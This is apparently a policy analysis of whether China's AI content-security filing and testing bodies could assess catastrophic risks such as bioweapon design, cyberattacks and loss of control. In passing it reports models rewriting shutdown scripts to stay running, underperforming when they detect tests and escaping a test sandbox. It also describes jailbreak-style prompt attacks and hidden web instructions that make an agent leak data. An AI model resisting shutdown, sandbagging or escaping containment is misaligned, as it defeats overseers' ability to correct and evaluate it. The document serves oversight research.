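*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found the same separation in a larger group of models. The team, most of them at Peking University, asked 32 models to design toxin-like proteins and ran the answers through software that predicts whether a sequence is biologically plausible and toxic. A model's refusal rate had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the share of requests that produced a sequence passing every check. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3 percent of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet both produced such sequences about 24 percent of the time. Some models that never refused were harmless because they could not design a plausible protein. These findings rest on software predictions, as nobody made the proteins.

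Refusal does help when it is nearly total. The five models that refused more than 90 percent of the requests produced flagged sequences at most 1.1 percent of the time. So the CAC would reduce the danger from casual misuse if it made companies train their chatbots to refuse such requests. But Quan and colleagues sent each request only once, and a determined user would try again.

Suppose a model independently refuses each harmful request with probability r. It refuses all n requests with probability r^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − r^n. If r = 0.95, the pass mark in the Chinese standard, a user who makes 50 attempts has about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once. After 14 attempts, the chance is already better than even.

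To keep a user's chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts below 1 percent, the model would have to refuse about 99.98 percent of requests, letting through only one in 5,000. A sample of 300 questions is far too small to confirm that, because a model could refuse all 300 and still have a true failure rate of about 1 percent. At that rate, a user with 50 attempts would have about a 40 percent chance of succeeding. An evaluator would need roughly 15,000 questions without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate was no higher than one in 5,000.

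But real attempts are not independent. A model set to give its single most likely answer may refuse the same question 50 times in a row, while a user who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) also found that refusals of biosecurity tasks vary between runs of the same test.

The value of r also varies between requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them on one try, but to 74 percent at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 percent to only 17.9 percent. If every question had carried the same 0.3 percent risk, almost all of them would have produced a harmful answer within 10,000 tries. The formula therefore exaggerates the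 risk when someone repeats a question chosen at random, and understates it when someone finds the questions that the model is more likely to answer harmfully. Finding them may not be hard, since innocent rewording sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Companies can also limit n. The standard requires them to announce that they will take measures such as suspending service to users who repeatedly enter forbidden content. Suspensions help limit n for a hosted chatbot but not for downloaded weights. An answer that gets through may also be wrong or incomplete, so the chance of building a weapon is much lower than the 92 percent chance of getting an answer.

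### Why averages suit censorship

An average pass rate is a sensible measure for content control. One forbidden answer about Party history does limited harm, and total harm is roughly proportional to the number of such answers, so a company that cuts its failure rate from 10 percent to 5 percent about halves the harm. With catastrophic risk, a few answers to one capable user could matter more than millions of harmless conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a developer expecting a million queries has to account for the one-in-a-million query.

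Another weakness of the Chinese averages is that the standard sets no separate pass mark for each risk. If the CAC added biological weapons as a 32nd risk, with the minimum of 20 questions in a refusal bank of 500, a model that answered all 20 and refused everything else would score 96 percent and pass. In the main bank of 2,000 questions, 50 answers that helped with weapons would lower the model's score by 2.5 percentage points, and it can lose ten and still pass.

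TC260 could easily fix this by requiring a perfect score on the weapons questions. But the test would still measure only whether the model refused to answer those questions.

### What carries over

Much of the procedure around the tests would also be useful for addressing catastrophic risk. The most valuable part is access to models before launch. The CAC would need deeper access, including to a version of the model without trained refusals, but it could request this through a procedure that companies already know.

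The documentation would carry over too. Zhang and colleagues want it to include a frontier safety policy, in which a company would name several capability thresholds above the model's present level and the extra safeguards for each. An official could then check a later model against a promise the company made before it had a product waiting to launch.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard also has good sampling rules. It sets minimum sample sizes, requires random selection and bars anyone from both labeling data and reviewing the labels in the same task. Amazon's blind grading applies the same principle more strictly.

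Companies must reassess a service after every important update, and this rule is at least as necessary for dangerous-capability testing as for content-security testing. The standard does not define "important update". For dangerous capabilities, the CAC would need a definition that covers new tool connections as well as new models.

The channels for reporting incidents would need more work. Companies must accept complaints, set deadlines for handling them and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. Complaints can identify answers that offend users, but someone who receives usable instructions for making a toxin will not complain, so monitoring staff would have to look for suspicious requests themselves. Zhang and colleagues also propose dedicated lines between frontier developers and the authorities, so that a company could report such a case quickly.

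### What does not carry over

The question banks would be of little help in testing for dangerous capabilities. Keywords can catch a banned slogan, but a moderator cannot interpret the string of letters that represents a protein. Even the best language model that Quan and colleagues used as a judge recognised only 17.5 percent of the sequences that the biological software had flagged. The standard also suggests that companies use a bank of risk questions to improve the model and then test it again. That is reasonable when the aim is better behaviour, but in a capability evaluation it would teach the model to refuse familiar questions without removing the knowledge needed to answer them.

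Test questions about weapons and their marking schemes can be dangerous in themselves. The experts who wrote the marking scheme for one of Reflection AI's biology trials left out several key steps so that nobody could use it as a guide. Chinese companies now hand over their question banks as routine paperwork, but the authorities would have to handle a bank of weapons questions much more carefully.

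The standard's pass marks would not transfer to capability tests either, because they all concern the content of data or answers. They do show that Chinese regulators will set numerical thresholds and expect companies to meet them, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based AI safety standards". Choosing a threshold for capability is much harder. All 13 models that Reflection tested beat the human experts' reference score on the pathogen test, so a rule that models must score below the experts would have blocked all of them, including those that anyone can already download.

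Dangerous-capability tests would need reviewers with different skills. Under the Chinese standard, companies train their data annotators in the law, the labelling rules and how to recognise the listed risks. Amazon's technical graders had a doctorate in a relevant field or were close to one, had worked on such weapons, or had spent decades in technical jobs at nuclear reactors. The organisations that drafted the Chinese standard include internet companies, computer science institutes, a police research institute and a housing platform, but no public-health or biosafety institute. Many of the specialists China would need work outside the CAC's field.

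The filing procedure also has no obvious place for secure testing. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took place at biosafety level 2, which requires trained staff and controlled access. Computer-based tests need isolated machines, and a frontier model without its safeguards is itself worth stealing. The standard requires companies to separate training systems from those that serve users, but it does not provide for a secure test site, and a test account at a provincial cyberspace office cannot replace one.

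### Ordering tests without running them

Supporters of redirection can answer that the CAC would only have to order these tests, not run them. Drug regulators rarely conduct clinical trials, and the current filing process already relies on each company's own assessment. Zhang and colleagues suggest, for example, that companies could run the Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier-risk tests on every new frontier model and report the results.

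This would spare the CAC the largest costs. Amazon had to invite more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants, and a regulator doesn't need to repeat that work. Some cyber tests are even cheaper. In the ones Reflection AI used, a model has up to 1,000 commands to solve a hacking challenge on an isolated machine, and software checks whether it succeeded, so no specialist has to grade the answer.

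But the CAC would still have to decide whether a company's evidence was good enough, and drug regulators employ doctors and statisticians to make that judgment. Amazon compared its model with internet search. Reflection tested Beam in a trial with 20 people, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, a rival open model, but included no group without a model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85 percent of the Kimi group's points.

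Reflection acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant, yet concluded that neither model materially helps novices. It based its "Limited" rating of Beam's biological risk, which compares Beam with other open models, partly on this trial. The trial had no internet-only group, so nobody can tell whether the one high scorer would have done as well without Kimi. An official who did not understand how the two designs differ might accept both as human uplift trials with reassuring results.

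A company that wants to launch a model can make it look safer without lying, by choosing a weak baseline, using a small sample or making only a half-hearted effort to elicit the model's capabilities. The problem is common. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work on reporting standards for chemical and biological evaluations, which found that no model report met all the criteria.

To make an order effective, the CAC would have to specify the threat model, the baseline, the minimum sample size, how much effort testers must put into elicitation, and the threshold. It would also need people who could read the raw results and repeat part of a test when something looked wrong. That might take a few dozen specialists, far fewer than the CAC would need to run every evaluation itself. They would still need the same kinds of expertise as the people running the evaluations.

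## Who in China can test for catastrophic risks

China already has some of the specialists the CAC would need, but few of them work for it. The closest are at CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, which has been under the CAC since 2018. Its public work on AI mostly concerns the security of products already in use. For example, after the open-source AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly through China in early 2026, CNCERT warned in mid-March that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. CNCERT later published separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers.

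Such warnings help people protect themselves from a faulty product. They don't measure how much a capable model would help an attacker, and they come too late to delay a launch. If CNCERT is one of the outside agencies that reportedly test models for the filing, it may have more influence before launch than its publications suggest, but Bit Wise could not identify those agencies.

### The industry ministry's tests

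CAICT has a longer public record of testing models, but it answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In July 2025 it published ratings for 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). CAICT tested for faulty code and for misuse, such as writing malware. It rated the risk "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

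The models did worst when asked to write code from a description. *AI Safety in China* reported in November 2025, when the full results came out, that non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts and that 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40 percent of the time against more advanced prompt attacks. They resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

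This test is closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation than anything in the filing, because the testers checked whether the code worked. But it didn't measure uplift over an ordinary internet search. All 15 models were open-source, so the test also came too late to keep the two high-risk ones from the public. CAICT publishes most of its results without naming the models, so a company with a bad result often avoids public embarrassment.

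CAICT has covered a narrow range of subjects. In its November 2025 report, it gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk very severe but unlikely in the near term. The report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, even though CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had spoken publicly about the importance of those risks. CAICT and the fintech company Ant Group had also examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model, a promising place to look for deception or dangerous plans. They reported that 6 percent of it touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content-security risk.

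In February 2026 CAICT added "frontier safety" to its benchmark, a category that includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. The systems to be tested included coding models, AI smartphones, agents and the platforms companies use to develop large models. In early results, agents that run on users' own devices seldom produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

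Companies register for these evaluations by invitation, and CAICT tests their products in June and July. Participants can receive a certificate, which gives a company with a safe product a reason to take part. But a company that suspects its model could help with a cyberattack can decline, and the scheme doesn't stop it from launching the model.

The ministry is also building a second benchmark through another of its institutes, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which began recruiting companies and experts to help in July 2026. Chen reports that the benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 risks in five categories. The national standard behind the filing also has 31 risks in five groups, so the centre is probably building a better way to test for the same things. Its methods, which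 include automated stress tests and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, would be useful for questions about weapons if these were added to the benchmark.

### The security ministries

Two other evaluation bodies are closer to the police and intelligence services. The Third Research Institute belongs to the Ministry of Public Security, and outside analysts generally regard the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center as an arm of the Ministry of State Security. Little is publicly known about which AI models either has tested. They should be better able than a provincial cyberspace office to handle attack code or a model without safeguards, and their ministries have substantial coercive power.

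The Ministry of State Security does take AI hacking seriously. In September 2026 its head, Chen Yixin, wrote in the CAC's journal that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber marked a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, as Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. But Chen listed the threat to political and ideological security first among six AI risks, and both of the models he named were American. An intelligence service that found the same ability in a Chinese model might prefer to use it secretly, which makes the ministry an awkward choice to decide whether the public should get the model.

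### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the strongest technical candidate. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo calls it perhaps the most capable Chinese institution for evaluating frontier models. The laboratory trains its own large models, so its staff know how training choices affect a model's behaviour and how test questions leak into training data. It also runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks for comparing models.

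The laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a framework covering seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between systems. The framework uses two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model crosses one should strengthen its safeguards and restrict deployment. A red line marks an intolerable risk, and crossing one means suspending deployment, development or both. In the first round of tests, some models crossed a yellow line but none crossed a red line.

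The framework therefore specifies in advance what a bad result should lead to, which the CAC's procedure does not. But its lines are not binding, so a developer can still release a model's weights immediately after learning that the model is in the yellow zone.

The laboratory's cyber tests also show how quickly results go out of date. In late 2025 it published PACEbench, a set of hacking tasks developed with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Earlier benchmarks often gave a model an isolated weakness to exploit. PACEbench added networks of several machines, uncertain targets, attacks that had to combine several weaknesses, and working defences. The seven models tested could break into some simple targets, but they did much worse on networks, and none got past defences such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded that current models were not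 yet a significant threat in real attacks. Less than a year later, Z.ai delayed releasing a model's weights because the model was so good at hacking. The laboratory has since added 17 complex scenarios.

Triolo points out that the laboratory has a conflict of interest because it develops models, receives government support, has commercial operations and might also be asked to judge its competitors. Alibaba or DeepSeek would have good reason not to give it an unreleased model. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand one, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval.

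After an open release, the laboratory can download the weights without permission, train away the refusals and test the resulting model. This is deeper access than a CAC official gets from a test account. For China's open models, the difficulty is therefore mainly timing, because testers get full access only when everyone else does.

### Beijing's institutes and CnAISDA

Researchers in Beijing have worked more on which risks to test for. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance develops international evaluation standards and ways to judge how mature a company's safety work is. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the scientist Zeng Yi, has a benchmark called ForesightSafety Bench, which extends to autonomous agents, AI used in science, and catastrophic and existential risks. It has also released a tool for checking the security of OpenClaw. Beijing's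 work overlaps with Shanghai's, since Zeng's group builds tests and the Shanghai laboratory has drawn its own red lines. The division of labour is therefore less neat than Triolo describes, with Shanghai building the testing infrastructure and Beijing defining the risks. Neither Beijing institute appears to have any power over whether an AI system is launched.

CnAISDA connects many of these organisations but does no testing itself. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. Its leaders credibly claimed official support, but its exact relationship to the government was unclear. Its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua.

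Several members of the network, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had run their own evaluations. Some tested for answers that might harm China's image, and others tested whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues could not always tell how good these evaluations were. CnAISDA can give a British or American institute a contact in China, and its members include Xue Lan, an important outside adviser to China's cabinet. His position may help the members argue for a rule but doesn't give them the power to enforce it.

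### Concordia AI's measurements

Some of the most informative recent results come from Concordia AI, which has no state authority. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from Chinese and foreign developers on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In its first report, in late 2025, the highest recorded risk index had risen over the previous year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. The risk indices of the GPT and Claude families stayed low even though these models were among the most capable, so safeguards evidently lower the index.

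In May 2026, *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The developers did not have to respond to these results. Some of the increase may come from changes in the tests, because Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform on July 19.

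DeepSeek went further and commissioned an evaluation of one of its models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on November 26, covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests. They agreed beforehand on a payment that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI compared the model with its predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

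They found that its dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. The model could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human reference scores on some benchmarks and might help troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences.

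The model's safeguards were weaker than its ordinary behaviour suggested. When attackers adapted their prompts to get around them, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails around the model recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those guardrails.

The loss-of-control results are harder to interpret. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. But Concordia AI saw frequent signs that the model recognised it was being tested, and advised caution about the results.

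This evaluation is good evidence that a Chinese organisation can test for most of the risks that concern Western institutes, but it is weaker evidence of oversight, because DeepSeek can decide not to commission another evaluation. The testers also used the model only through an API, so they could not study what would happen if someone retrained the downloaded weights. If the number in the model's name is a date, August 13, the findings appeared more than three months after that version was finished.

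### TC260's new working group

TC260 is the best existing route from these testers to the CAC. On March 20, 2026, the committee announced an AI safety working group, WG9. Until then, the group that handled most of its AI safety work also covered fields such as quantum computing.

Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the new group. Its four vice-chairs are Zhang Zhen of CNCERT, Wei Kai of CAICT, Sheng Xiaobao of the police ministry's Third Research Institute and Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. The group brings together most of the state's likely testers in the committee that writes the standards behind the filing. At its first meeting, on March 31, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise one another's evaluation results.

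The priorities that TC260 published four days later were more cautious, covering the grading of AI applications by security risk, companies' security maturity, human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails and data protection. The work on agents and guardrails could lead to tests for loss of control or weapons assistance, but no item is specifically about either risk. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a similarly cautious 90-page TC260 report on agents. Most of the report's 11 threats are near-term problems, such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, although it also discusses limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

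If WG9 wrote a standard for dangerous-capability tests, companies would probably treat it as binding once the CAC asked for the results in the filing, as they did with the content standard. WG9 could set the threat models, baselines and sample sizes, but the CAC would still have to decide what to do with a company that failed.

### What developers do under the present rules

Developers have few obligations to fill the gap. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, says that Chinese rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. ChinAI quotes her as saying that the system depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

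Public evidence of testing is scarce. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases from nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Only 31 releases had published results. China Economic Review reports that the researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. For the other 13, the company disclosed something about safety but no result that could be matched to the model.

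The filing requires a self-assessment of any public chatbot, so the companies must have run some tests in private, but those tests cover content. Nobody outside the companies knows how often they also checked whether their chatbots would help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the regulator will not find out unless it asks.

Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter and seldom make it a research priority. Several people at the World AI Conference in Shanghai said American chip controls left them too little computing power for safety tests. This is partly convincing, since testing an agent on long tasks takes a lot of computing power. But they had an obvious interest in getting more chips, and a shortage does not explain why a company would keep quiet about tests it had already run.

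Weak safety practices also exist outside China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three developers: DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. DeepSeek received its grade in July, before its commissioned evaluation and its policy on systemic risk.

In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments on AI agents. The AI Industry Alliance, which works with CAICT on its evaluations, led the effort and has since run security tests of OpenClaw on cloud platforms. These platforms are a sensible place to intervene because one provider can protect many users.

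Z.ai restrained the release of GLM-5.3 more directly. In August 2026 the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai also published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks and worked with vetted security partners. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, with no end date for the restriction.

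Two weeks may be long enough to fix some vulnerabilities, but the delay doesn't limit what the model can do once its weights are released. It is still a useful precedent because it shows that a leading Chinese developer can launch a model before uploading its weights and let outsiders test it in between. If the CAC or the commerce ministry required this interval and let the testers extend it, the Shanghai laboratory would no longer get access on the same day as everyone else.

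In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety under Wang Yinglei, who had overseen platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department grew out of a data team and still seems to work mainly on data. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) lists its work as finding, generating and cleaning training data, setting standards and evaluating quality. KrASIA's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* (2026) describes a data organisation of around 1,000 people. Better data can make a model safer, but there is no sign so far that many of them test for dangerous capabilities.

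### Skill, access or a link to the regulator

Most of all, China lacks a link between its testers and its regulator. If the Shanghai laboratory found that an unreleased model had crossed a red line in biology days before its planned launch, no published rule would oblige the laboratory to tell the CAC, the CAC to consider the finding, or the developer to wait. Someone might well telephone an official, and because officials have so much discretion, the call might work. But that would depend on personal connections and on whether the official was willing to delay a national champion because of a finding by a laboratory that builds competing models.

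Access before launch is also a problem, because the laboratories that could use it best get it only by invitation. The CAC could largely solve this by requiring companies to give an approved tester the unfiltered model as part of the filing. This would matter most for closed models such as ByteDance's Doubao, which outsiders cannot download even after launch.

Chinese testing looks stronger for cyber risks than for biological ones. CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI have all run serious cyber tests. The published work on biology relies mostly on benchmarks, and no Chinese body appears to have published a trial with novices, as Amazon has. China has plenty of virologists and secure laboratories, so improving the biology tests would largely mean involving them, which would take time and money but no scientific breakthrough.

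Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, have proposed a permanent risk assessment centre for open-source AI that would bring together companies, safety experts and regulators. They argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess open models or track their spread. Such a centre could avoid the Shanghai laboratory's conflict of interest if it built no models of its own. But it would need the right to see model weights before they were uploaded, and an authority willing to act on its findings. People close to China's regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice still means security and control of information.

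## How far Chinese law and policy already cover catastrophic risk

China's binding rules barely address AI-assisted weapons or loss of control over AI. Chinese authorities have written a good deal about both, but nearly all of it is in documents that companies do not have to obey.

Chinese rules form a hierarchy. The national legislature passes statutes, and the State Council, China's cabinet, issues regulations that rank below them. Ministries and the CAC issue measures, such as the Interim Measures. These bind companies but must implement a statute or a State Council decision. Standards and guidance rank lowest. Most standards are formally recommendations, but the CAC can make one compulsory in practice by asking for the results in a filing, as it does with GB/T 45654-2025.

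### Three versions of the safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework comes closest to an official account of catastrophic risk. TC260 has published a version every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2024 version already acknowledged weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The 2025 version explained the weapons danger more fully. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training gives models dual-use knowledge, which has both civilian and military uses. TC260 warned that terrorists might get this knowledge through models that look up documents before answering, and recommended keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons out of training. Unlike refusal training, this would limit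 what a model knows. But much of the science a weapon maker needs is ordinary chemistry and microbiology, which few developers would want to leave out.

TC260 pays close attention to cyberweapons in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It warns that an attacker can now direct a complex attack in everyday language, and might build and spread weapons that operate without a human. It also warns that an AI agent with a legitimate task could start attacking computer systems to complete it.

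The treatment of loss of control has changed the most. In 2024 TC260 said it could not rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control, according to The Straits Times. In 2025 it added that a sudden leap in intelligence might precede this. It also made preventing loss of control a principle, and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

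By 2026 TC260 was describing models that had reportedly rewritten shutdown scripts to keep running, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or escaped an isolated test environment and broken into real systems outside it. TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety evaluations, which is a problem for a regulator that relies on test accounts. The problem extends beyond American models. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a testing sandbox at AISI.

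The newest version also discusses self-improvement, which earlier versions had touched on only by mentioning a leap in intelligence. Its preface says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which each gain in ability speeds up the next, and calls for vigilance in case the technology develops beyond what humans can predict and control. TC260 promises to study common norms for dealing with "catastrophic risks" from AI, and in the same paragraph calls innovation and development the first priority.

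### Grading, testing and oversight in version 3.0

Under version 3.0, as under its predecessor, the authorities grade a risk by the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use, then choose measures to match the grade. Two of these factors describe use, and a model still inside the company has no public users, so its grade would have to rest almost entirely on its intelligence. A hospital's scheduling assistant could easily receive a higher grade than an unreleased model with expert knowledge of pathogens.

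TC260 began turning the grading system into a formal standard ten days after it released the 2025 version. China Briefing describes a later draft that classifies the security of AI applications. Grading applications helps regulators of banks or hospitals decide which products to watch, but a frontier developer needs a grade for the underlying model.

Officials have described a more promising approach to testing. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework, describes three layers of checks: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. The tests change as the technology does. This arrangement could catch a company that chose a weak baseline or made little effort to elicit a model's abilities.

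But in the same report Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, said that China urgently needed routine professional testing of guardrails, poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components. He spoke three days after the framework came out, so the three layers were still largely a plan.

Version 3.0 favours oversight through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new technology under supervision and officials tolerate some mistakes. A sandbox suits an open-weight release much less well than a product that its maker can withdraw. TC260 itself acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy.

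The framework is not law. On CCTV's programme *新闻1+1*, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that it is not mandatory but called it a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to. A company that ignored it would break no rule, but a CAC official with wide discretion over a filing might still count that against the company. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the CAC's technical centre worked on the framework with research institutes and companies, which gives it some weight.

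Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed. Some of those standards were in force within another nine months, but they covered the labelling of AI-generated content.

### What the other documents ask of a developer

| Document | Legal force | What a developer has to do |
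|---|---|---|
| National Emergency Response Plan (February 2025) | Plan for government | Nothing specific to AI models |
| Emergency guidelines for generative AI (September 2025) | Guidance | Prepare for incidents, monitor the service, contain harm and report |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (October 2025) | Statute | Nothing new |
| AI ethics review measures (April 2026) | Binding | Have a committee review projects before they proceed |
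| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Joint guidelines | Improve the ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |

The emergency plan lists AI security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". This gives officials a reason to watch for AI incidents and to set aside money and staff for them. The plan does not specify what developers should test or when they should stop.

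TC260's emergency guidelines are much more practical. Under them, companies should set up response teams, hold drills and monitor a model's inputs and outputs in real time. If an incident occurs, they should contain it, for instance by suspending the service or retraining the model, then notify the regulator and review what happened. *AI Safety in China* groups the incidents covered into content security, data security and cyberattacks. Content incidents include a model sharing hacking techniques, but the guidelines contain nothing on other dangerous misuse or on loss of control.

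The guidelines rank incidents in four levels according to the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, for example, belongs to the most serious level. All three criteria fit incidents that have already done damage. For catastrophic risk, the authorities most need to hear about a discovery such as a company's staff finding before launch that a model could guide a novice through making a toxin. But at that point there would be no disrupted service, loss or harm to measure.

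The revised Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal rank of the five. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and oversight. The article is in a chapter on what the state will promote, and *AI Safety in China* concludes that it creates no binding obligations for developers. It may mainly serve as a legal basis for later rules.

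Chinese authorities have gone further with agents. The guidelines that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026 name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave the final decision with the user. The Straits Times describes the duty to improve detection and intervention as a requirement, but that duty is hard to enforce without a minimum level of performance. A developer that raised the share of improper actions its agent blocked from 60 to 70 percent in a year would have improved, but the remaining 30 percent might include the actions that matter most.

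The ethics review measures have had less attention from people interested in catastrophic risk, but they cover a stage that the filing does not. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions issued them in April 2026. Companies, universities and research institutes must set up committees to review AI projects before they proceed, and some high-risk projects need a further expert review. AI Safety in China reports that the final text dropped an earlier phrase that required committees only "where conditions permit".

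An ethics committee could ask whether a planned model might help someone build a weapon, months before the CAC had a test account. But its members would usually work for the developer, and a review before training cannot measure abilities the model does not yet have. CAICT and another standards institute plan to write detailed standards for the reviews. If the standards included dangerous-capability tests at set points during development, the measures could become one of China's more useful tools. They would also put much of the work under the industry ministry instead of the CAC.

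The state can also act without any of these documents when it is the customer. Zhang and colleagues recount that when OpenClaw spread through companies and local governments, central regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. The state can contain a risky product this way, but this power does not extend to a private developer's servers.

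### The planned AI law

China still has no national AI law. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, said the government would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of an AI system.

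AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting from the same week, describes the planned protections as among the most comprehensive against AI escaping human control, but gives no timetable. Compulsory standards that applied from the start of development could close the gap that the Interim Measures leave for internal models.

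Three days after Wang's announcement, the legislature's Standing Committee ended a session in which it passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica and amended 15 others, including the Emergency Response Law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law from the session, but the committee ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

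The State Council had already put AI legislation in its work plans for 2023 and 2024, so a promise to speed up is weak evidence that a law is near. Legal scholars have meanwhile written their own drafts. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' version would require providers to assess a model's risks before and during deployment and maintain a system for managing them. A 13-page draft from Nanjing University, published in April 2026, is less detailed and would leave most duties to later rules. Its definition of high-risk AI includes systems capable of "social mobilization", so the concern behind Article 17 of the Interim Measures could carry over into a new law.

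Other Chinese commentators do not want a comprehensive law yet. According to AI Safety in China, two state media articles that month argued that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

### The proposal in full

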